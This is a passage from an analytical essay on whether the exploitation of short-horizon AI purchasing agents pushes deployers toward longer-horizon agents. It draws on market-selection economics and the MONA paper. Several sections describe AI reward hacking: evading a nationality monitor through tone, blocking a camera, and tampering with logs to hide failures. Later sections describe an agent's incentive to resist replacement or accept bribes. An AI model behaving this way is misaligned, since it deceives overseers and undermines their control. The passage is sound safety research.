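Losses can push deployers toward longer-horizon agents only if deployers notice that they are losing money and trace this to a short horizon. Project Deal suggests that even noticing the loss can be difficult. After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06.

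Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made, without knowing which model had made each set. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and eleven preferred the Haiku result. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. An ordinary user would have even less evidence, because she would see only one result. A surcharge that arrives months later would be harder still to connect to the original deal.

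A firm with proper accounts should be better at spotting losses than a group of colleagues trading ping-pong balls and snowboards, but business results vary for many reasons. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs, plus or minus $2,094. A steady loss of $600 a year, as in the purchasing example, would be hard to spot against that much variation. A real shop owner also can't repeat the same year to find out what result is typical.

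An owner who notices a loss may not blame the agent's horizon. Anthropic could read Claudius's messages and follow its losses closely. It blamed helpfulness training, weak memory and a lack of suitable tools, and responded with newer models, better information and stricter procedures. The shop's results improved without any change meant to make the agent value the distant future. Given what had gone wrong, Anthropic's diagnosis was probably about right.

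The losses documented so far give deployers more reason to want agents that take their costs into account and resist manipulation than agents with longer goal horizons. This is true even where the law makes deployers bear the loss from every bad deal.

Developers might still lengthen horizons while trying to fix these other problems. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic suggested that developers might eventually train models to manage businesses by rewarding sound decisions. If the reward depended on profits over several months, the developer would be training the model on long episodes, even if the only aim was to stop it selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Vending-Bench 2 could have a similar effect. A model that neglected later months would probably finish the year with a low balance, and its developer could train for a higher one without realizing that a short horizon was the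 cause.

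## Whether competition weeds out deployers whose agents are exploited

Competition could favour longer-horizon agents even if deployers never work out why their agents lose money, provided that firms with short-horizon agents fall behind their rivals. Exploited firms might shrink or fail. Deployers might switch to agents that seem to do better. Developers might also train agents to do whatever keeps customers, and arrive at a longer horizon that way. These processes run at very different speeds, and the failure of losing firms is usually the slowest.

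### How slowly an exploited firm falls behind

Suppose two firms each start with 120,000 in capital, earn 5% a year on it and reinvest everything. One of them uses the purchasing agent that loses 600 a year to a supplier's clauses. That is a tenth of its first year's profit, and it cuts the firm's growth from 5% to 4.5%. If the losses grow in line with the firm, the size of its rival relative to it after ten years is

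$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.045}\right)^{10} \approx 1.049.$$

The rival is only about 5% larger. After fifty years it is 27% larger, and after about 145 years it is twice as large.

Ordinary luck easily hides a gap like this. If each firm's annual growth also varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, independently of the other's, the exploited firm still has about a 46% chance of being larger after ten years.

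Heavier losses bankrupt a firm sooner. If twenty suppliers each took 600 a year, the firm would lose 12,000 a year against a first-year profit of 6,000, and it would run out of money in its fifteenth year. But its owners would probably notice the problem long before then. The firms most likely to go bankrupt are therefore those whose losses are large enough for somebody to act on them before the firm fails.

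### What economists have proved about market selection

The market selection hypothesis holds that only well-run firms survive competition. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace it to the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive if they make profits, whether through reasoning or by accident. In 1953, Friedman used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, because firms that don't will tend to lose resources.

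Alchian's version was more modest. He compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If every bakery in town uses the same short-horizon agent, none of them falls behind because of it. This could easily happen, since many competing firms may build on the same few models.

Later work showed that even efficient firms can lose out. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modelled firms that share the same technology, face fixed prices and grow by reinvesting their earnings, and found that the profit-maximisers take over. But prices normally change as some firms grow and others shrink, and this can affect which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley report that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones in models that allow for this.

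The result closest to the argument about horizons concerns patience. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. Whether a trader survives in the long run depends on her discount factor and the accuracy of her beliefs, and her attitude to risk makes no difference. In a companion draft, *The Market Organism* (2006), they combine the two into a survival index:

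$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \ln\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_s^i}.$$

β is trader i's discount factor. The sum measures how far her probabilities for each event s, written $\rho_s^i$, are from the true ones, $\rho_s$, and it is zero if her beliefs are correct. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually has almost nothing left to consume. So among traders with equally accurate beliefs, all but the most patient end up this way.

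Patience can also make up for mistakes. A trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has a belief penalty of about 0.020. If her discount factor is 0.98, her index is about −0.041. A trader who is right about the coin but has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.051, so the better-informed trader vanishes.

This seems to favour long horizons, though not through exploitation. The impatient trader pays the market price for everything, and her wealth shrinks because she chooses to spend more of it early. The process can also be very slow. If two traders have logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and yearly discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, the patient one's consumption relative to the other's doubles about every 66 years. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), which calibrates a related model, calls the selection of accurate investors "excessively slow"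 even when all investors have the same preferences.

The result also requires the total supply of goods to stay within fixed bounds and markets to be complete. In incomplete markets, overoptimistic traders can push asset prices so high that well-informed traders choose to save less and disappear from the market. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the original theorems, which covered traders who learn and have different discount factors. The simpler result for traders with fixed beliefs has a separate proof.

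Maximising profit can even reduce a firm's chances of survival. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define a profit-maximising firm as one that maximises the expected discounted value of what it pays its owners. Above a certain level of capital, each extra unit earns less in the firm than the owners would gain by taking it out, so the firm pays out everything above that level. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm is virtually certain to fail at some point, because a long enough run of losses will exhaust its limited capital.

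Suppose a firm starts with 100. It has a 60% chance each year of earning 22 and a 40% chance of losing 18. If its owners take out everything above 100, six bad years in a row will always bankrupt it. The chance of this in any given six years is only about 0.4%, but sooner or later it will happen. If the owners instead take out 2 every year, the firm's capital goes up by 20 in a good year and down by 20 in a bad one. Its chance of never going bankrupt is then

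$$1-\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^5 \approx 87\%.$$

If the cautious firm's agent loses 1 a year to a supplier and the owners take out 1 instead of 2, the firm is as likely to survive as before. It may also find investors, since Dutta and Radner show that a firm can attract capital without maximising profits, as long as it offers the market rate of return. They conclude that if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost none of the firms that survive for a long time will have been maximising profits. A firm that loses a little to exploitation but keeps a large reserve could therefore outlast a more profitable firm without one.

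### From owners to the agents they employ

These results concern the owners of wealth or the firms they finance, and none directly concerns the agents those owners employ. A patient owner can hire a cashier who thinks only about today's wage, as long as the cashier's choices do little harm to next year's profits. Blume and Easley's theorem does not imply that a patient owner's AI agent will also be patient.

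Competition among firms can select among their agents only if further assumptions hold. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) uses the standard requirements for selection: variation, heredity and differential propagation. For the horizons of purchasing agents, variation means that rival firms use agents with different horizons. Heredity means that a firm keeps the same kind of agent as it grows, and that new firms copy the agents of successful ones. Differential propagation means that an agent's horizon affects profits enough to change how fast the firm grows.

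Of the conditions for selection, heredity is probably the least likely to hold. The exploited firm in the example takes decades to fall noticeably behind, and it is likely to replace its agent many times before then. If each new agent comes from whichever developer has the best offer that year, the firm's size will have little to do with its current agent's horizon.

The simulated market avoided this problem because selection acted on the agents themselves. Each run started with 20 language-model agents that answered arithmetic problems, and each agent had a slightly altered copy of the same instructions. Market success determined which agents survived and influenced the next generation. The agents developed undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded, which suggests that competition can change agents in unplanned ways when their instructions are passed on directly. The experiment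 isn't evidence about exploitation, because the agents had no opportunity to scheme against each other.

### Switching agents without knowing why

A firm can change its agent much faster than it can outgrow a rival. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, distinguish between wealth moving to successful traders and people learning from one another. They expect learning to matter more in slow markets, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, and the movement of wealth to matter more in busy financial markets. Deployers of AI agents are more like the housing market, because word of a better agent can spread in weeks while the profits from using one take years to build up.

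Suppose half the firms in an industry use agents that are being exploited, and each year one in five of these firms switches to an agent that avoids the loss. After ten years, only about 11% of these firms still have the old agent. If nobody switched, and the exploited firms grew at 4.5% a year while the others grew at 5%, the exploited firms would still have almost 49% of the industry's capital after ten years. Even if only one in fifty exploited firms switched each year, switching would reduce the exploited share of the industry more than slower growth would.

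But firms can also switch in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, the supplier pays 100 for each clause and collects 150 a month later. A firm that tested an agent that signs the clauses alongside one that refuses them would get the following results.

| Length of trial | Cash change with the agent that signs | Cash change with the agent that refuses | Agent with the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
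| 1 month | +100 | 0 | Signs |
| 2 months | +50 | 0 | Signs |
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 6 months | −150 | 0 | Refuses |
| 12 months | −450 | 0 | Refuses |

A firm that judges the agents on cash after two months would choose the exploited one. A supplier could make the problem worse by delaying the first bill until the usual trial period is over. Switching therefore favours longer-horizon agents only if deployers count unpaid bills or compare results over a period long enough for the costs to arrive. Otherwise, competition between developers could reward agents that make the first few months look profitable.

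### Whether protection is worth its cost

A firm that understands its losses may still decide to accept them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that protection against money pumps can cost more than it saves. He criticises the argument that advanced AI will avoid money pumps and so behave as if it maximised expected utility, but his reasoning about costs also applies to deployers.

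He gives the example of company boards. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a warehouse. From best to worst, Alice ranks the sites Hull, Leeds, York; Bob ranks them Leeds, York, Hull; and Carol ranks them York, Hull, Leeds. By two votes to one, the board prefers Hull to Leeds, Leeds to York and York to Hull. A landlord who owned all three sites could in theory charge the board a small fee for each switch to a site it preferred, until it was back where it started.

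Companies face strong competitive pressure to make sound decisions, yet many boards vote by majority. Bales infers that either exploitation of such boards is rarely a serious problem in practice, or the benefits of majority voting outweigh it. He sees the same pattern in democracies, whose preferences can change with each government.

Protecting against a weakness is useful only if someone would otherwise exploit it, which requires them to know about it, want to use it and have the means to do so. Even then, closing the weakness may not help much, because a counterparty who is determined to take advantage of the board can lie to it or rely on better information instead. Protection also takes effort that could go into other improvements, such as making an AI system better at financial reasoning. Bales still expects competition to make AI systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be,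 especially in situations that they often face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation, but he doubts that it will make them fully immune.

One reply is that AI agents face far more counterparties than boards do, and at a much faster rate. Suppose one offer in 10,000 is a trap that costs 50, and protection costs 200 a year. A board that votes on 100 proposals a year would lose an average of 0.50 a year, so protection wouldn't be worth buying. An agent that handles 1,000 offers a day would lose an average of 1,825 a year, so protection would pay for itself in under two months.

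Counterparties may also get better at finding weaknesses. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to ask for many quotes in parallel, start negotiating long in advance and keep going after repeated failures, because their time costs so little. An agent could search for exploitable firms in the same way. Bales leaves open whether AI systems would exploit each other more than people do, but notes that access to a system's source code might make some kinds of exploitation easier for an adversary.

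The speed of these markets would also help deployers, because an accountant can find a pattern in a trap that an agent falls into 36 times a year, but not in one that a board falls into about once a century. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could reduce the profits firms make from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phones. That would require an agent that takes the whole contract into account, which an episode-myopic agent does not.

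The reply therefore makes it more likely that frequent, similar traps are worth fixing, but it doesn't show that a longer goal horizon is the best fix. If most of the loss comes from one type of clause, a deployer may get most of the benefit by dealing with that type alone.

### A human chief executive with short-term AI

How much competition penalises short-horizon agents also depends on who supervises them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagined a contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers that pursue only short-term goals. AI runs the other entirely, including its long-term strategy.

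Barak and Edelman expect the AI-run firm to have little or no advantage. They argue that the distant future is harder to predict, so beyond some point greater intelligence adds little to a simple rule of thumb. Powerful computers, for example, improve weather forecasts much more over days than over months. They also expect long-horizon goals to be harder to train. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent rewarded only at the end gets its reward about 35% of the time on a ten-step task but only about 0.5% of the time on a fifty-step task.

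If Barak and Edelman are right, firms could use short-horizon agents without falling behind, and competition would put little pressure on them to change. Some of their evidence is out of date. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games, but language models have since made money running a simulated business for a year. Competing against rivals may still be difficult for these models. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI chief executives in charge of competing companies for 500 simulated days, with control over pricing, procurement, marketing, research and service. Most of the AI chief executives had negative mean returns. However, no company had a human chief executive, so the experiment doesn't show which of Barak and Edelman's firms would win.

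Barak and Edelman's contest leaves out a weakness of the human-led firm, which is that its agents can be exploited. The chief executive cares about next year's money, but she can protect it only in the decisions that reach her. Barak and Edelman have in mind work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software that has to pass a set of tests. A purchase order with a surcharge due in February is different, because the agent's score doesn't count the surcharge. If the agent signs a thousand orders a day and she reads ten, the firm may behave like a short-horizon agent in the other 990.

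### What firms select when they punish visible failures

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how developers could end up with long-term goals that nobody wanted. In his example, a firm has an AI write code and judges the result by its computing costs and what users say in the first hour. This rewards the AI for good code, but also for hiding evidence of trouble, for example by tampering with logs or faking user reports. When the firm discovers the tampering weeks later, it adds those cases to the training data as examples of what not to do.

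The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that the firm would discover later, which means it now cares about what happens after the first hour. Christiano adds that this could also happen through selection alone. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and misbehave whenever they can gain from it quickly, while 5% have long-term goals and wait, a firm that removes the visible offenders will favour the 5%. For example, if each round of checks removed half of the short-term systems and none of the others, the long-term ones would be in the majority after five rounds.

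Edelman replied that firms would have to ignore the problem for this to go badly wrong, and asked who would bear the costs of misaligned AI. Climate change is hard to solve because the people who emit carbon dioxide bear very little of the harm, but he thought a misaligned AI would be more like a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies spend money to avoid because it puts them at risk. Another commenter expected society to bear the most important costs, because firms would stop the visible failures without looking for the cause. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt a firm's profits, but thought firms could often use further training to fix whatever hurt profits, whether or not this solved the underlying problem.

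Edelman's answer seems right for the supplier's clause, because the deployer usually bears the loss and so has a reason to act once it notices. Christiano's point concerns what happens next. Suppose the firm gets the bill in February, marks the agent's January signature as a mistake, and sends the example to the developer for training. The agent then loses reward for its January action because of something that happened in February. In effect, the developer has extended the episode by a month, even if it only meant to correct a purchasing error.

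Switching to a longer-horizon agent may harm people other than the deployer that was losing money. Suppose the firm replaces its agent with one that values the next five years. It saves 600 a year, but the new agent has more reason to resist shutdown or gather power. If the agent did either, the firm would bear only part of any resulting harm. A deployer that counted only its own gains and losses might therefore choose a longer horizon than would be best for everyone.

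### Selection across episodes

Christiano's example is one case of a more general problem. Developers often train each agent on its results within an episode, while also comparing agents over many episodes and keeping the best. The comparison can reward behaviour that the training doesn't.

Suppose a developer trains 100 purchasing agents on their monthly cash results. Once a year, it ranks them by annual total and replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. The monthly training pushes every agent towards signing the supplier's clause. But an agent that refuses all year finishes 450 ahead of one that signs, so the yearly ranking favours refusal. In their experiments with gifts to the next day's agent, Krueger and colleagues also found that adding an outer loop sometimes made agents act to improve results in later episodes.

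A developer can do something similar without a formal outer loop, by trying several training settings and keeping the model that performs best over a year, or by dropping models that lose customers. Both methods are weaker than training itself because they choose among a few candidates instead of adjusting the model after every episode. If all eight candidates sign the clause, choosing the best of them won't produce one that refuses.

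The outer process also selects for behaviour, which may not reveal the agent's goals. An agent that values next month's money would pass the yearly ranking, but so would one that had only learned to reject any contract with a later charge. The two would differ when a supplier tried something new, such as a discount today in exchange for worse service next month. The first agent could refuse this offer without having seen one like it before. The more varied the counterparties' tricks, the more likely a developer that selects on long-run results is to favour agents that plan ahead over those that follow a fixed list of rules.

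### Competition for patience

Deployers may also want patient agents because they could get better deals that way. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people often prefer to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. Human negotiators come with their own preferences, but a deployer could in theory choose an AI agent's preferences before bargaining starts.

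In Rubinstein's bargaining model, a firm's agent that proposes first to the repair workshop gets 53% of the gains if both sides have discount factors of 0.9. If the firm raises its agent's discount factor to 0.99, its share rises to about 92%. If the workshop then does the same, the firm's share falls to about 50%, so neither side has gained much from making its agent more patient. Hadfield and Koh warn that choosing agents' preferences in this way could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys some of the gains from trade.

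This pressure could lengthen agents' horizons more than the pressure from exploitation does. A horizon of a few months is enough for an agent to refuse the supplier's clause, but in bargaining an agent gains by being more patient than the other side, however patient that side is. Still, a round of bargaining may be short, so a firm may be able to get this advantage by telling its agent not to hurry, without giving it any goals for the following year.

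Hadfield and Koh also suggest that one type of agent could do better against another by strategically exploiting it, so the best agent for a firm to buy may depend on what other firms are using. They leave open how competition affects which agents developers train and deploy. After counterparties took advantage of their agents, Anthropic gave its shopkeeper cost data, stricter procedures and newer models, and Wang and colleagues gave their bargaining agents written rules. These are the best-documented responses to such exploitation, and neither was an attempt to lengthen an agent's goal horizon.

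Developers may lengthen their agents' horizons for reasons other than exploitation, since many already want agents that can carry out long tasks. Hadfield and Koh cite a proposed test in which an agent gets $100,000 and has a few months to make $1 million on a retail platform. A developer that trained for this would have to reward results over months even if every supplier were honest. The evidence that exploitation was the cause would be clearer if a developer started scoring its agents over a longer period after counterparties had exploited them, while the tasks stayed the same length.

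## What a deployer could do instead of lengthening the agent's horizon

The last premise of the deployer argument is that an agent with a longer goal horizon is the cheapest remedy. The supplier's clause costs the purchasing firm 600 a year, so no remedy is worth more than that if the clause is the only problem. But a remedy that stops the clause may leave other losses in place. Five offers show the differences:

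- Surcharge clause: the supplier takes 100 off this month's bill and collects 150 next month.
- Credit note: in January, a trader offers the firm 1 for a note that will pay 120 in March.
- Deadline sale: late on the 31st, a buyer offers 70 for stock that would fetch 100 the next morning.
- Late deliveries: a supplier takes 100 off this month's bill and then delivers late next month, which costs the firm 150. The agent can predict this from the supplier's reputation, but the contract doesn't mention it.
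- Early payment: the firm can pay 100 now to take 150 off next month's bill.

An episode-myopic agent scored on the month's cash accepts all of these offers except the early payment, the only one that would benefit the firm.

### Rules, approvals and tenders

A cap on monthly spending wouldn't stop the surcharge clause, because the clause lowers this month's bill. The firm would need to limit commitments, perhaps by banning any term that costs money after the month ends. Such a rule is easy to write, as were the ones that protected Wang and colleagues' bargaining agents, but it also blocks useful contracts. If a cleaning company charges 100 a month, or 85 with a twelve-month contract, the ban costs the firm 180 a year. It also wouldn't prevent the credit note or the deadline sale, since the agent makes both sales without promising anything.

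Human approval is more flexible. Suppose a manager must approve every deal with effects beyond the month, and each check takes five minutes of the manager's time, worth 60 an hour. At two deals a month, the checks cost 120 a year. At twenty, they cost 1,200, twice what the clause would have cost. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the problems with groups of interacting agents. A second AI could do the checking for less, but Project Vend's AI chief executive approved most of the requests for leniency it received. Approval also can't bring about the early payment, because the agent has no reason to propose it.

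A reserve price works well for things the firm sells. If the agent can't sell the stock for less than 95 or the note for less than 115, it can't make either bad sale. But someone has to keep the reserves current, and a reserve of 95 on fish that will spoil overnight can block a sale at 70 and leave the firm with nothing. For purchases, a limit on today's price doesn't protect against the surcharge clause, because the clause makes today's price look better.

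The firm could also keep a record of past deals for the manager who approves new ones. Showing it to each month's agent would change nothing by itself, since February's agent can already see what January's clause cost and signs anyway. Firms could also share their records, so that a supplier known for late deliveries would lose customers, but they would have to agree on common rules and reveal some of their prices. If agents can write to the record, an ambitious goal that arises in one copy of an AI could spread through it to others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists persistent memory among the ways this could happen.

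Competitive tendering brings the price of the credit note close to 120. It can also shrink the loss on the surcharge clause, but it doesn't reduce the later charge if the agent picks the winner on today's price. The firm can prevent the surcharge loss by requiring bidders to state the total cost over the life of the contract, though this adds some paperwork. That requirement doesn't prevent late deliveries, because no supplier will include them in a bid, and it doesn't help when only one workshop can do the repair.

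### An end-of-episode charge

All of these measures restrict what the agent may do. An *end-of-episode charge* instead changes the agent's incentives during the month by adjusting its score for the assets and debts left at the end.

Subtracting the 150 debt from January's score turns the gain of 100 from signing into a loss of 50, so the agent refuses. It still maximizes only January's score, and would sign the next such clause if the firm stopped subtracting the debt.

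Later months need slightly more care, because an agent shouldn't take the blame for debts it inherited. The firm can do this by counting only the change in debts and assets over the month:

$$\text{score} = \Delta\text{cash} + \Delta\text{assets} - \Delta\text{debts}.$$

Suppose the firm introduces the charge in February, after January's agent has already signed.

| Choice | Change in cash | Change in debts | Score without the charge | Score with the charge |
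|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: sign | +100 | +150 | +100 | −50 |
| January: refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February: sign again | −50 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| February: refuse | −150 | −150 | −150 | 0 |

February's agent pays the old 150 either way, and paying it no longer hurts its score because the payment also removes the debt. Signing again now lowers its score by 50 instead of raising it by 100. The monthly scores also add up correctly. An agent that signed all twelve clauses would score −50 each month, or −600 for the year, which is the firm's true loss.

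Under the same formula, the credit note scores 1 − 120 = −119 and the deadline sale scores 70 − 100 = −30, so the agent refuses both. If the stock is fish that will be worthless by morning, selling it scores 70 and the agent rightly accepts. The early payment scores −100 + 150 = +50, so the agent now makes a good investment that no ban or approval rule would have prompted. Companies that keep ordinary accounts already record most of the debts and stock used in the formula.

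The late deliveries are harder to account for because they aren't in any contract, so somebody has to estimate their cost. The estimate needn't be accurate to be useful, since any figure above 100 will make the agent refuse this discount. An estimate of 90 would let the deal through and cost the firm 50. If the estimate is too high, though, the agent will also turn down discounts from suppliers who would have delivered on time.

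The charge also gives the agent a new reason to influence the bookkeeping. A supplier could call the 150 a "conditional service fee", and an agent that knows the accounts don't count such fees as debts would have a reason to agree.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They aimed to prevent *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, such as tampering with a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later.

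Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it in the episode. MONA strengthens it only according to

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}.$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing what the action leads to, of how useful the action will be later. For the surcharge clause, $r^I$ would be 100 and $r^A$ would be −150 if the overseer read the contract. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent optimises its rewards over several steps and receives the approval at the end, which is almost the same structure as the monthly charge.

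They tested MONA in three environments, comparing it with ordinary training on the same reward signals.

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second language model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, so a program that always returned that answer would pass. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

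In the loan application experiment, the agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationality labels, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance stayed the same, at about the best level possible without using nationality.

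In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents that optimised over many steps blocked the camera and scored twice. The fully myopic agent, guided by approval calculated from a policy that already behaved well, pushed in one box as intended. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to succeed, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

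These experiments test short-sighted training better than they test far-sighted approval. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast host Filan (2025) that the model rating the tests probably favoured thorough ones somewhat, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He also thought the loan summaries stayed useful partly because the applications were short enough for the agent to repeat nearly everything in them. In one loan experiment, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. Only the grid world depended heavily on approval, and there the researchers could calculate it from a known solution, which a firm doesn't have for next month's purchases.

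Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced MONA's perfect approval with simple classifiers that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the reference results released with the original grid world, an agent with ordinary training hacked its reward in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with perfect approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The best agent trained with the classifiers never hacked either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence of what learned approval could do with full training.

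MONA may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to miss excellent strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance, like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. Filan raised the concern that a business's overseer may reject an unusual plan that would have made money. Lindner added that producing the approval is expensive, but noted that training on human feedback already works a little like MONA, since developers typically optimise one response at a time.

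### When the charge depends on long-run results

The strongest reply on behalf of longer horizons is that something still has to predict the later costs. A clerk can read the figure 150 in a contract, but nobody can look up the cost of late deliveries or an offended supplier. The firm would naturally train a model on how past deals turned out to predict the later cost of new ones. If its data follow each deal for two years, the agent will start turning down deals that go wrong eighteen months later. Its effective horizon is then two years, although its goal horizon is still a month. A defender of the fifth premise could say that the firm has in effect bought a longer-horizon agent.

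This matters for safety because the estimate can create incentives that nobody intended. Suppose the firm's records show that profits fell by 500 whenever it replaced its agent, because the new one took time to set up. A model trained on these records would estimate that having the same agent next month is worth 500. If the agent can spend 100 on making itself harder to replace, and this raises its chance of staying from 50% to 90%, the estimate rises by 0.4 × 500 = 200. Resisting replacement therefore raises the agent's score this month by a net 100, even though it doesn't care about next month.

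Farquhar and colleagues found a version of this problem in the loan environment when they replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result was used as the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised only one step, but it went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action looks good to the overseer rather than on its actual consequences.

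Farquhar and colleagues also rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on results. In the safest, overseers ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the job themselves. An overseer can also predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. Prediction markets and simulations are riskier. In the loan example, traders might notice that a summary contained hidden information and bet on a high reward, without telling anyone that the agent had cheated. The riskiest way is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores the action by it.

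A charge read from a contract is near the safe end of this ranking. Scoring the agent's January decisions by the bill that arrives in February is at the unsafe end, because it lengthens the episode. A model trained on past deals is in between. Filan suggested that the danger is greatest when an overseer can foresee a good result but not the bad means that would produce it. An overseer who foresees both will reject the plan, and one who foresees neither will give it no credit. A model that predicts next year's profits from a spreadsheet could easily predict the good result and miss the bad means.

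So a charge learned from long-run results recreates some of the risk, but probably less than a long goal horizon would. The agent gains only from what the estimate counts, and the firm can inspect the estimate and remove the 500 for keeping the same agent. The firm can't edit a goal inside a trained model so easily. Carlsmith makes a related point about short-horizon AI that proposes plans for a person to approve. If such an AI learns to fool its supervisor, it will probably propose plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans optimised for taking power. He also worries that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term one, and that using short-horizon AI this way may not compete with training long-horizon systems directly.

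Training with a charge also doesn't guarantee that the agent's goals stay short. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but can't rule out goals that a model picked up elsewhere. Krueger and colleagues reported their experiments with gifts to the next day's agent in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which warns that changing the training regime can expose incentives that hadn't previously shown in a system's behavior. Adding a charge based on long-run results would be such a change.

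### What a longer horizon would cost the deployer

A longer-horizon agent would handle most of the five offers without anyone writing rules or estimating charges. It would also refuse a new trick that causes a loss later, provided it could foresee the loss. The table compares lengthening the horizon with the other remedies, assuming the agent understands each offer.

| Remedy | Surcharge clause | Credit note | Deadline sale | Late deliveries | Early payment |
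|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on later commitments | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Still refused |
| Human approval | Stops it if the manager reads the terms | Stops it if the rule covers sales | Stops it if the rule covers sales | Stops it if the manager knows the supplier | Still refused |
| Reserve prices | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it | Still refused |
| Record of past deals, used alone | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Still refused |
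| Tender on today's price | Shrinks the loss | Nearly removes the loss | Helps if other buyers are available that night | Misses it | Still refused |
| End-of-episode charge | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the estimate is high enough | Accepted |
| Agent that values next year's money | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Accepted |

The last row looks best, but a longer horizon creates new ways to exploit the firm. Suppose a supplier demands 200 today and threatens to delay next month's deliveries if the agent doesn't pay, which would cost the firm 300. An episode-myopic agent refuses, because paying would lower its score by 200 and the delay wouldn't change its score. A supplier that knows this has nothing to gain from the threat, especially if carrying it out would cost the supplier money too. An agent that values next month's cash would rather lose 200 than 300,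 so it pays, and the supplier can repeat the demand next month.

An agent that looks even further ahead might refuse, to discourage future demands, but that works only if the supplier believes it will keep refusing. An agent that is immune to threats can also lose the firm money, because some threats are fair warnings. If the firm really owes the 200 and the supplier will stop deliveries until it is paid, an agent that ignores the warning saves the firm 200 this month but costs it 300 the next.

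A charge can keep some of this immunity if it counts only the debts and assets in the accounts. A threat to delay deliveries then doesn't change the agent's score, so the agent still refuses to pay. The immunity disappears if the charge also includes an estimate of what angry suppliers might do.

A longer horizon also makes deferred bribes possible. Suppose the agent cares about staying in use as well as about the firm's money. A supplier asks it to approve an invoice that is 400 too high, and promises glowing reviews next quarter that would persuade the firm to keep it. An episode-myopic agent doesn't care about next quarter's reviews, so the supplier would have to deliver something it values before the month ends, while the inflated invoice still counts against its score. A small bribe may be enough, however. Redwood Research warns that AIs that seek reward, or something close to it, are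 often so easy to satisfy that outsiders could sway them, perhaps without breaking into the developer's systems.

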